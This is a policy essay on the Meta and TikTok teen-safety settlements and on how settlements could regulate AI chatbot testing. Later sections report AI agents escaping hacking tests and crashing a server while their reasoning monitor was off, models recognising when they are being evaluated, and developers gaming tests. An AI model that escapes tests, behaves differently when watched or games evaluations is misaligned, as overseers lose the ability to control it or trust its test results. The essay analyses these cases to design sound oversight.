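Neither of the last two systems is clearly better. The second protects more teenagers, but it makes far more adults submit identification or a face scan than the third does, and people who worry about privacy will object to that. A company can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so negotiators should decide which matters more before they set the ceilings.

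In return, ComplexDiscovery points out, the attorneys general gave up their child-privacy claims over the data Meta needs to train software to recognise children under 13. A federal privacy law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service collects such data. The release is defensible, since Meta would otherwise have risked a lawsuit for building the tool that the states demanded. It doesn't bind the FTC, which enforces the same law. The states should make sure that Meta uses the data only to estimate age, because a model that can identify 12-year-olds would also be useful for keeping them on the app.

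### The auditor

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to Fortune. A bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general chooses the auditor together with Meta, so either the committee or Meta can reject a candidate. ComplexDiscovery describes Meta's obligations as lasting a decade, so some of them may have no outside check in the later years. The opioid distributors' monitor also serves for only half as long as their settlement terms last.

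The auditor can access Meta's staff and systems, raw and aggregated data, and internal documents and communications, as needed to evaluate the settlement's terms. A summary from Meta would be enough to confirm that the company had launched a time limit, but raw data lets the auditor look for signs that teenagers are getting round it, such as a new adult account that appears on the same phone a minute after a teenager's account locks.

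The auditor can report concerns to the committee of states without asking Meta first. If the auditor finds a "material weakness", Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are non-binding. For example, if the auditor found that one teenager in six evaded the limit through a second account, and this counted as a material weakness, Meta would have to act. If the auditor only suggested a better way to detect second accounts, Meta could decline. The states can still ask the judge to punish a breach, whether or not the auditor calls it a material weakness.

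The Alabama Attorney General says that the auditor and the states will regularly assess both whether Meta has introduced the features and how well they work. Assessing how well they work matters because an app can lock every teenager out at midnight without improving their sleep. It is also a significant improvement on the opioid settlement, whose monitor mostly checks whether each distributor follows its own policies.

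The public will probably learn little of what the audits find. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit founded by former employees of social media companies, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Meta has legitimate secrets, such as the signals it uses to catch children who lie about their age, but hiding the percentage of teenagers it fails to catch is harder to justify. Parents could use that figure to decide whether to allow Instagram, and researchers could compare it with results from other apps.

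### TikTok's deal with Alabama

Alabama sued TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, in April 2025, accusing them of addicting children to harmful content and lying to parents about safety (Alabama Attorney General, 2025). The parties settled in late September 2026, shortly before trial.

Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, describes TikTok's changes as roughly similar to Meta's. TikTok must limit teenagers to two hours a day, block them from midnight to 6 a.m., offer a feed that is not personalised and bar cosmetic procedure filters. A prompt interrupts them after 15 minutes of continuous use and again after 60 and 90 minutes. TikTok must also strengthen its age checks and content moderation, and set teenagers' accounts to private by default. The changes apply only in Alabama.

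Keller compared the two agreements and found TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" next to Meta's, even though some passages are identical. A headline such as "two-hour limit" is therefore not enough to judge what a company has agreed to do. The limit is much weaker if the company has no fixed accuracy target for identifying teenagers, or if a teenager can dismiss the lock screen. The public could not easily compare the agreements, because officials released the TikTok settlement late on a Friday afternoon in an unsearchable file, and Keller had to prepare a usable copy.

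TikTok pays $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it, for a total of $300 million. Huamani reports a first payment of $100 million for restitution and remediation, so the remaining $16.2 million of the upfront money may be for something else, such as legal costs.

More than 60% of the money, $183.8 million, thus depends on whether other attorneys general reach qualifying settlements within a set period. This gives Alabama a financial reason to recommend the deal to them quickly, and gives them a reason to treat its opinion of the terms with caution.

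Alabama also stands to gain under the Meta settlement if TikTok accepts strict enough rules. These incentives could conflict. If dozens of states copy Alabama's terms and those terms are weaker than Meta's, Meta can argue that TikTok's obligations are not "substantively equivalent" and refuse to pay the extra $5 billion. The states would then have given up their claims against TikTok and lost the extra money from Meta.

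### The states outside the Meta deal

New Mexico kept its own cases and has won far more money per resident than anyone else. In March 2026 a jury awarded it $375 million over child safety, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026), and in August it won the $567 million abatement order. Attorney General Raúl Torrez told Fortune that the multistate deal was weaker than New Mexico's result.

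The largest award, in October, concerned privacy. A Santa Fe jury had found that Facebook wilfully misled people about their data, misinformation, hate speech and other matters. It counted 43,899,720 violations, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). At the statutory maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty would have been $219.5 billion. Judge Francis Mathew wrote that the evidence supported the maximum rate because the conduct was intentional, lasted for years and involved senior leaders. But he reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $569 per violation.

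New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for at most $3.4 billion. The penalty grows by 15% a year, or about $10 million a day, until Meta pays. Vanian (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* that Meta says it is confident of winning its appeal. An appeals court could well cut the award, since the jury counted roughly 20 violations for each of New Mexico's about two million people.

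In the multistate privacy deal, most of the 51 governments settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for a combined $459 million. Even the $3.4 billion ceiling that Meta proposed for New Mexico, a small state, is about seven times as much. The other attorneys general may have had weaker statutes or older claims, and they avoided years of appeals. But if New Mexico's award survives in roughly its present form, they almost certainly undervalued their claims.

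Texas settled alone for $1 billion, which is less per resident than the guaranteed part of the multistate deal. Florida is still in court, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the others of settling for "peanuts". If Florida had joined the multistate deal at the average rate per resident, it would have received about $1 billion guaranteed and up to $1.4 billion in total.

| Deal or award | Amount | Per resident |
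|---|---|---|
| Meta and 51 governments, guaranteed | $12 billion | about $42 |
| Meta and 51 governments, maximum | $17.1 billion | about $60 |
| Meta and Texas | $1 billion | about $32 |
| TikTok and Alabama, up front | $116.2 million | about $22 |
| TikTok and Alabama, maximum | $300 million | about $58 |
| New Mexico's child-safety awards | $942 million | about $440 |
| New Mexico's privacy penalty | $25 billion | about $11,700 |

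The settlements were better for the states than they look in the table. New Mexico had to win at trial, and Meta can appeal. The settling states will receive their guaranteed money even if higher courts later accept Meta's defences. New Mexico's success probably also helped the other states, because Meta's lawyers had seen a jury find against the company five months before the Oakland trial began.

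### Terms that a legislature could not impose

Keller's most serious objection is that many of the laws state legislators have proposed for social media, and many of the attorneys general's legal claims, would violate the First Amendment. She thinks settlements appear to let states avoid this problem, and that the users whose access they limit have no real opportunity to object. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation has called the Meta settlement a bad deal for teenagers and all social media users. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, points out that any settlement is a compromise and rarely satisfies advocacy groups.

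The objection is much stronger against the two-hour limit and the night block than against hidden like counts and muted notifications, which barely restrict what anyone can say or read. The limit and the block keep a 17-year-old from political news and private messages as well as from beauty videos. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that barred registered sex offenders from social media, partly because it closed off so much lawful speech. The Constitution presumably also gives some protection to teenagers who have committed no crime.

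However, a time limit applies whatever the posts are about, and courts are more lenient towards such rules. A state would have to show that the limit serves an important interest and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. It might succeed if it had good evidence about sleep and compulsive use. Some of the settlement's terms might therefore be constitutional as laws, although there is a real risk that courts would strike down the longest lockouts.

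Defenders of the settlement can answer that Meta agreed to it. A private company may close its app at midnight, and no teenager has a constitutional right to an Instagram account. In 1986, in a case about promotions in Cleveland's fire department, the Supreme Court held that a consent decree can provide broader relief than a court could have ordered after a trial. The cigarette makers also gave up legal rights by agreement.

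But Meta can give up only its own rights. Its users also have a right to receive information, and they did not sign the settlement. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled in 2024 that government officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing someone else's speech. That case began when a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association. A teenager could argue that the states used the threat of a ruinous verdict to make Meta limit teenagers' access to speech.

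This argument would probably be hard to win against the Meta settlement. The states had made detailed claims about Meta's own conduct, a judge had allowed most of them to go to trial, and Meta had excellent lawyers and enough money to keep fighting. The deal therefore looks more like an ordinary settlement than censorship by threat. The argument would be much stronger if an attorney general with a weak case frightened a small AI company into changing its chatbot's political answers.

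Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, drew the opposite lesson, telling Bansal and Hendrix that Meta admitted law enforcers can regulate platform design when it asked a court to approve these protections. Her claim goes too far, because Meta denied the allegations and a company can accept a term simply to end a lawsuit. The settlement also creates no binding precedent about what the First Amendment allows.

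A better reply to the complaint about democracy is Zweifel-Keegan's observation that the terms closely resemble child-safety duties that would soon have applied to social media companies anyway. To that extent, the attorneys general were following elected legislators. But the public had no time to comment on the final terms, because Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on the day she received it. When the US Justice Department settles a civil antitrust case, federal law generally requires it to publish the proposed judgment and accept public comments for 60 days. States could adopt the same practice without new legislation, and a few weeks' delay would have done little harm in a case that had taken almost three years.

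### Paying states to bind competitors

Keller has found no precedent for a company that pays state officials a "bounty" to impose rules on its competitors. The escrow laws in the tobacco settlement come fairly close, since a state that refused to pass one risked losing much of its settlement money. But legislatures had to vote on those laws, whereas the attorneys general can satisfy Meta's condition through lawsuits and settlements.

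An attorney general may judge a claim against Snap or YouTube partly by how much money it would bring in under the Meta deal. The contingent payment averages nearly $100 million per member of the group. That money could encourage an office to pursue a weak case, or to insist on Meta's terms where they fit badly. A night block makes sense for a feed of short videos, but it could stop teenagers from using Snapchat to message a friend in trouble. A competitor could also tell a judge that the state is suing it to get Meta's money.

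In *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, Swift and Dinzeo (2026) observe that the settlement's structure could help Meta by putting its competitors under the same rules while leaving its recommendation business largely intact. Large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. An age-check system that costs $50 million a year would be a minor expense for Meta but might put a start-up out of business.

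Meta replies that the protections will be fully effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This claim serves Meta's interests, but it is largely true. An Alabama teenager who obeys both two-hour limits can still spend four hours a day between Meta's apps and TikTok, and then watch YouTube. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls the settlement a "down payment" on safer social media across the industry, which suggests the states wanted the clause as much as Meta did.

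They could have pursued the same aim without the bounty. The opioid agreement had attorneys general promise to seek the same data-sharing duty from national pharmacy chains, without paying them for success. The Meta settlement could also have guaranteed all of the money from the start and begun the second phase of Meta's product changes when competitors accepted similar limits. An attorney general would still have had a reason to seek common rules, without needing to care whether the deal with TikTok met Meta's definition.

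### What the settlement left alone

The settlement's most obvious omission is infinite scroll, the design that loads new posts for as long as the user keeps going. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, raised it with Bansal and Hendrix. Massachusetts had attacked infinite scroll, among other features, in its own suit. Tennessee had asked for changes to autoplay, short videos and disappearing content, and Baker Donelson says the uniform national terms will replace those requests. Because the case settled after four weeks of evidence, Tennessee also lost the chance of a ruling on them.

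Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an organisation that sues technology companies, objects that the deal relies too much on parental controls and does too little about the algorithms that keep children on the apps. The commentary in Fortune defends the settlement for building some limits into the product instead of relying on tools that parents have to find and switch on. Both are right about different terms, since the daily limit works without a parent's help but the alternative feed works only if the teenager chooses it.

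The privacy group EPIC wants more action on the data practices behind the harm. A platform that records which videos keep a particular girl watching can still use that data during the two hours she is allowed. The limit reduces her exposure but doesn't change what the recommendation system is designed to do. This may be the settlement's largest weakness, but Meta would also have fought hardest on this point, since targeted advertising and personalised feeds are the core of its business.

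The main terms that Bansal and Hendrix list also do not cover what Meta's AI chatbots say to teenagers. The states drafted their 2023 complaint around Facebook and Instagram, only weeks after Meta launched its AI assistant. A teenager locked out of Instagram at night will presumably lose access to any chatbot inside the app, but could still use Meta's separate AI app or ChatGPT. A time limit would also do little about a chatbot that encourages self-harm in the first ten minutes.

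## What a settlement could require of an AI model and its testing

The Meta settlement mostly controls when and how long teenagers can use an app. A settlement with a chatbot company would also need terms about what the model outputs and how the company tests it. State attorneys general listed most of what they want in two letters to AI companies in 2025.

### The two letters

On 25 August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the chief executives of Meta, Google, OpenAI and other AI companies, after journalists had found chatbots holding sexually suggestive conversations with children. They wanted company policies to include guardrails against sexualising children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States*. They did not propose any specific enforcement action, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter for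 them.

In December the Attorneys General (2025) were much more specific. Forty-two of them sent 13 companies a list of 16 demands, which included:

- testing models for harmful sycophantic and "delusional" outputs before release, and publishing the results
- letting outside auditors examine the models, and letting academics test them before release and publish without the company's approval
- keeping a public log of incidents, with response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs
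- recalling a model if the company cannot stop its dangerous outputs
- naming the executives responsible for safety, and counting safety in their performance reviews
- separating decisions about safety from efforts to raise revenue

The attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. People tend to like agreement, so the model learns to flatter them. The attorneys general therefore also wanted companies to train the raters.

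A chatbot is easier to recall than a physical product because the developer can quickly switch every user back to an older version. OpenAI did this in spring 2025 after an update made its chatbot sycophantic.

The attorneys general defined a delusional output too broadly for a court order. Their definition covers any output that is false or likely to mislead the user, and any output that sounds human. A chatbot would therefore produce a delusional output by getting a train time wrong or by saying it is happy to help. The breadth matters little in a letter, but a company could not obey an order to prevent all such outputs.

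The companies said little in public. OpenAI said it shared the attorneys general's concerns, Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI accurate, and Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The attorneys general wanted formal commitments by 16 January 2026 but asked for them by email, so outsiders can't easily tell which demands any company accepted. Six of the 11 states now suing OpenAI had signed the letter, based on the signatories listed in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*.

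A company can later drop commitments it made voluntarily. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. A settlement can prevent this by binding the company's next owner.

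### Settlements that already regulate testing

Massachusetts included such a clause in its 2025 settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state accused Earnest of using automated lending models without testing whether they treated groups of applicants differently. Until 2017, one model considered how often former students of an applicant's college defaulted on their loans, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card. The company denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

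The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, requires the company to test its lending models for discrimination every year and again after a "trigger event", such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must also keep an inventory of every model, with its training data, dates of use and test results. It may no longer use the college default rate or the rank of an applicant's school as an input.

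The ban on two inputs is easy to enforce, because anyone with a list of the model's inputs can check it. The testing duty is weaker, because the agreement doesn't specify how large a gap between groups counts as a failure, and Earnest draws up its own list of trigger events. A lending model is far easier to test than a chatbot. It produces a score for each application, and the company then approves or rejects the loan and sets a price, so a tester can compare the results for different groups. A chatbot's responses are harder to compare because it can answer a distressed teenager in millions of different ways.

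The FTC had gone further in December 2023 with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition cameras had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years and to set up a monitoring programme before using it again, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition* explains that the programme must block any system that lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence of accuracy". The FTC has long used similar words in health advertising cases, where they mean objective tests by qualified people using accepted methods. Rite Aid's chief executive must also certify every year that the company is following the order, according to the FTC.

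Rite Aid therefore needs evidence before it switches a system on, which is what the attorneys general want from chatbot companies. But Baker Botts says the programme must also block any system that creates or contributes to a risk of harm to consumers. Taken literally, that rule would ban every chatbot, because a model that talks to millions of people about their problems will always create some risk. A chatbot settlement would have to specify how much risk is acceptable.

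OpenAI has already made safety commitments to two states, although these commitments rest on charity and corporate law. In October 2025 it wanted California and Delaware not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Both states' attorneys general supervise charities. Delaware's represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

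The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also publish a yearly progress report and meet regularly with the attorney general's office. The only sentence about teenagers is much weaker. It says OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which OpenAI could arguably do by keeping its existing safeguards unchanged.

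Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), which considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, found mixed results. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. The update also found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The committee's part-time directors can stop a dangerous test only if someone tells them about it, and the update could not tell whether they knew about earlier escapes before the attack on Hugging Face.

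Other states could copy the safety committee with the power to stop a release, but they would need different leverage. Google and Meta are not charities and do not need an attorney general's consent to reorganise. The memorandum also preserved both sides' rights in other litigation, so it did not prevent California from suing OpenAI a year later.

### Which terms a court could enforce

A judge can generally punish a company for breaking an order only if the order clearly specified what the company had to do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonably designed" data security programme without specifying what the programme had to include. LabMD had fought the order, whereas a company that settles can agree to vague wording. But when the state returns to court, it may find that the wording requires very little.

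A settlement with an AI company could cover the company's claims, its product's features, the model's behaviour, and how the model is evaluated and developed. Each term can be precise or vague.

| Subject | A term a court could enforce | A term that is too vague |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | publish the test method beside any advertised error rate | be honest about safety |
| Product features | close open-ended role-play to users the system estimates are under 18 | make the app suitable for teenagers |
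| Model behaviour | correct any character that claims a medical licence within 24 hours of a report | never give harmful advice |
| Evaluation | fail fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in a specified test | perform reasonable safety tests |
| Development practice | stop a hacking test if an agent reaches the internet without permission | build no self-improving model unless it shares human values |

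A company's claims are the simplest thing to regulate, as Texas showed with the error rate Pieces Technologies advertised. Product features are also fairly simple to regulate, because an investigator can open the app and check them. A feature that depends on the user's age also needs a limit on mistakes, like the ceilings in the Meta settlement.

Model behaviour is harder to regulate through a settlement because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a company with hundreds of millions of users promised that its model would never encourage self-harm, it would probably break the promise within days. The judge would then have to punish a company that might have done excellent work, or ignore the breach and weaken the order. It is more realistic to require the company to fix reported failures quickly, or to limit how often failures happen. To enforce such a limit,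 the state needs a test that measures how often the model fails.

A settlement could set precise terms for how a company develops its models. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing on 7 July. Its system for monitoring the agents' reasoning was not running during these tests. A settlement could require the monitor to run on every hacking test, and could bar staff from restarting a test after an escape until a named executive had signed a written explanation. The company's records would show whether it had complied.

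The states have asked for much broader orders. Some of the eight suits filed in October seek to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Researchers have no accepted test for such alignment, and people disagree about what those values are. A judge who granted such an order would have to either invent a test or effectively forbid the research.

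A settlement could instead require a developer to follow its own published safety policy, so the state wouldn't have to write one. But the developer can rewrite the policy. Not For Private Gain compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, with a document it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. The older policy provides for outside evaluations, while the newer document says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". A state that relied on such a policy should attach a dated copy to the settlement and require the developer to get the state's consent before weakening it.

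### A pass mark for self-harm conversations

A state could draft an evaluation term that reads: "Before releasing a model, the company must show with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated self-harm conversations." In these conversations, a person or another AI model plays a user who mentions suicide or self-injury. The term could count it as a failure if the model explains a method, encourages the user to go ahead or discourages them from getting help.

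The number of conversations needed follows from a short calculation. If the model fails in a share *p* of conversations, it gets through one conversation safely with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The state wants this probability to be no more than 5% for a model that fails in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000:

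(1 − 0.001)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The company therefore needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. (The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate the company wants to rule out.) A company that ran only 100 conversations and saw no failures could rule out only failure rates above about 3%, which would be a very weak assurance.

Even a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 conversations allows a lot of harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a model that only just met the limit failed as often in real conversations as in testing, it could fail more than 1,000 of these people a week. This figure is rough because test conversations are often harder than real ones.

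| True failure rate | Clean conversations needed | Failures in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 10 |

A settlement should also not treat the permitted failures as acceptable. The limit determines whether the company may release the model. It should not excuse the company from investigating a death or prevent the family from suing.

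The zero-failure rule can also hurt good companies. A model that fails in 1 conversation in 5,000 has one-fifth of the failure rate the limit allows, but only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure. The state can solve this by asking for more conversations and allowing a few failures. In each row below, a model that fails in 1 conversation in 1,000 still has only about a 5% chance of passing.

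| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 75% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 98% |

Allowing five failures in 10,500 conversations is probably the best of the three choices. Computer time is cheap, and a company that fails by bad luck will argue, with some justification, that the test is unfair. This limit may sound worse politically, because an attorney general would have to explain why the agreement allows five failures.

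Somebody also has to grade the conversations. If a clinician spent five minutes on each of 10,500 transcripts, grading would take 875 hours, so a company would probably use another AI model for most of it. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of good conversations would report about 105 failures that never happened, which clinicians could review in a day or two. Missed failures are a bigger problem because no clinician would review them. If the grader misses one failure in five, a clean test needs about 3,750 conversations instead of 3,000 to support the same conclusion. Clinicians should therefore also check a random sample of the conversations that the grader passed.

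### What existing tests have found

Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, asked 13 clinical experts to rate how dangerous a direct answer to each would be, and put every question to each chatbot 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group. In the next group, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. The versions tested are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current products, but the method would suit a settlement because others can repeat it.

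Gemini's low score was only a partial success because it also often declined to answer low-risk questions, including requests for basic statistics. The draft term would reward such refusals, so the settlement needs to limit them too. For example, it might require the model to give a useful answer in at least 95% of conversations in which a user asks how to support a suicidal friend. McBain's team counted direct answers without judging every sentence in them, so their scores can't simply be converted into failures under the draft term.

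In October 2025, OpenAI published results from its own test, which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the earlier version. The remaining 9% is 90 times the limit in the draft term. But OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard cases and defined a bad answer more broadly than the draft term does, so the result does not mean that GPT-5 failed 9% of suicidal users. The same model could pass one test and fail another by a wide margin, so a pass mark means very little until the parties agree on the test conversations and the definition of failure.

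OpenAI also reported that its clinician graders agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If clinicians disagree on roughly a quarter of the answers, no grader can reliably detect a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 under a broad standard such as "an appropriate response". The settlement should therefore define failure as only conduct that almost any clinician would condemn. The state can set a looser limit for poor but less dangerous answers.

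Sycophancy needs a different kind of test. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked three models mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. In about 15% of cases, a model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. In about 44%, it replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. The researchers counted both as sycophancy, but most users would welcome the correction. A settlement should limit only changes from correct answers to wrong ones.

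This design avoids some of the free speech problem because the test uses questions with known answers, so the state doesn't have to decide which political or religious opinions a chatbot should hold. But the test doesn't cover the worst cases, in which a user asks whether to stop taking medication or describes a delusion over several weeks. For those, testers would have to simulate the user's relationship with the chatbot as well as the question.

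### Who writes the tests

The company knows its product best and has the strongest reason to write an easy test. If it chose 3,000 conversations in which the user says "I want to die" in plain English, a model could pass and still miss a teenager who hints at the same thing in slang. The calculation above protects the state against a lucky result on the chosen conversations, but not against a bad choice of conversations.

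Small variations on the same scripts can also make a test look larger than it is. If a tester writes 30 scripts and runs each one 100 times, the result is 3,000 conversations but only 30 kinds of user. If the model always fails with a kind of user that nobody thought of, more runs of the same scripts will never reveal it. Teenagers need a separate test, because if they make up a tenth of the 3,000 simulated users, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above 1% among them.

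Clinicians and testing specialists independent of the company should probably write the test conversations after studying real chat logs. The company could point out errors but not veto a test. Few attorneys general employ such specialists, but the company can pay for them. California's memorandum already lets the attorney general hire experts to review OpenAI's major transactions and charge the nonprofit for them, and a settlement could do the same for testing.

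A company could train its model on the test conversations, so that the model passes without behaving better in other conversations. The testers should therefore publish enough examples for the company to understand the standard, keep most of the conversations secret and replace them regularly. They also need to test the model that the public will use. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a popular ranking of chatbots, where it came second. The publicly released version later came 32nd.

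A company that repeats a test enough times can pass by chance. Suppose it makes 20 slightly different versions of a model, each of which fails in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000. Each version has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company could release a version that passed and truthfully report a perfect score, though that version is no better than the other 19. The settlement should require the company to report every attempt and to use new conversations after a failed attempt.

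### Long conversations and frequent updates

Most of the tests described so far use short exchanges, while the worst known cases developed over weeks or months. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A test should therefore include conversations with hundreds of messages, and some in which the chatbot remembers earlier sessions. Another AI model can play the user, but clinicians should check that it behaves like a real person, because a simulated teenager who explains every feeling clearly would make the test too easy.

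The settlement must also specify whether to count failures per reply or per conversation. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it replies. In a conversation with 100 replies, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, a company that counted per reply would meet it, while one that counted per conversation would exceed it by a factor of 95. Parents care about the whole conversation, so the state should require companies to count per conversation and should set the mix of conversation lengths used in testing.

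A single test before release is not enough, because developers change their chatbots constantly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot sycophantic. The company later explained that the update had looked good in its standard tests and in trials with users, but that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The model had seemed slightly off to some of its expert testers, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

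The Earnest settlement's trigger events offer a solution if the list is binding and fits chatbots. A new model should trigger the full test, and so should a change to how a model remembers users or responds to signs of distress. For small changes, a test of 300 conversations could quickly show whether the failure rate had jumped above 1%. The company should still repeat the full test every few months, because many small changes can add up to a large one. A strict rule for every change could delay an urgent repair, so the settlement could let the company release an emergency fix at once and test it within a few days.

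### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. An AI model may do something similar without anyone programming it to, because it learns what tests look like and may behave more carefully when it detects one.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. Later models are probably better at it. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently during it, but a state could not assume that a good score predicts good behaviour with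 real users.

Testers can make simulated conversations more realistic by imitating the spelling mistakes, changes of subject and long gaps in real chats. They can also run the same conversations with and without a hint that they are tests. If the model fails once in 3,000 conversations with the hint and 30 times in 3,000 without it, the lower figure is almost certainly misleading. Testers could conclude less from a small difference, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

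The strongest check is to measure failures in real use. Each month the company could take a random sample of 10,000 conversations in which users mentioned self-harm, remove the users' names and have clinicians review the ones that a grader flagged. If the model failed at the highest rate the draft term allows, the clinicians would expect to find about 10 failures. If they found 60, the test before release would have missed something important, and the settlement could require the company to stop offering the model to minors until it fixed the problem.

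Reviewing real conversations poses a serious privacy risk, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and details other than their names can often identify them. The reviewers should see as few full transcripts as possible, and the state should normally receive only the totals. The sample would miss users whose distress the company's software did not detect, so some of it should come from ordinary conversations.

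## How settlement terms are checked and enforced

After a company signs a settlement, the state has to check whether it is keeping the terms and make it comply if it isn't. Facebook's 2012 privacy settlement with the FTC is a well-documented case in which the checks failed. An outside firm reported on the company every two years and approved its privacy controls, yet in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of the settlement.

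### From a breach to a fine

Large settlements usually require the company to send the state regular reports, which an executive often has to sign. An auditor may check the reports, as in the Meta settlement, or a monitor may do so, as in the opioid settlement. A state that suspects a breach typically has to notify the company and give it a few weeks to "cure" the problem before going to court. This cure period is reasonable for a late report but bad for the release of an untested model, because the company could break the term, keep the users it gained and run the test afterwards. A settlement should therefore allow no cure period for serious or repeated breaches.

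If the settlement is a consent judgment, the state can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt. The judge can fine the company daily until it complies, or make it pay for the harm it caused. Federal courts require clear and convincing evidence, and they excuse a company that had fair grounds to doubt whether the order covered its conduct. An assurance of voluntary compliance is usually weaker, because the state has to file a new case. In Texas, however, a breach is prima facie evidence that the company broke the state's consumer law, so the state wins on that point unless the company rebuts the evidence. Pieces Technologies would have to do so if it advertised another unexplained error rate.

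Statutory penalties can be too small to matter to a company the size of OpenAI. California allows up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction under its Unfair Competition Law, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A company that left a required safety monitor switched off for a year would owe at most $2.2 million if the court counted by day. The parties can agree on larger penalties in advance. At $1 million a day, the same breach would cost $365 million, and the state would not have to prove how much harm the breach caused.

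### Changing an order when the product changes

An order that names one model stops being useful when the company replaces that model, so a settlement should define the product by what it does, for example as any chatbot the company offers to consumers in the state. The settlement's tests will still go out of date, and somebody will want to change them.

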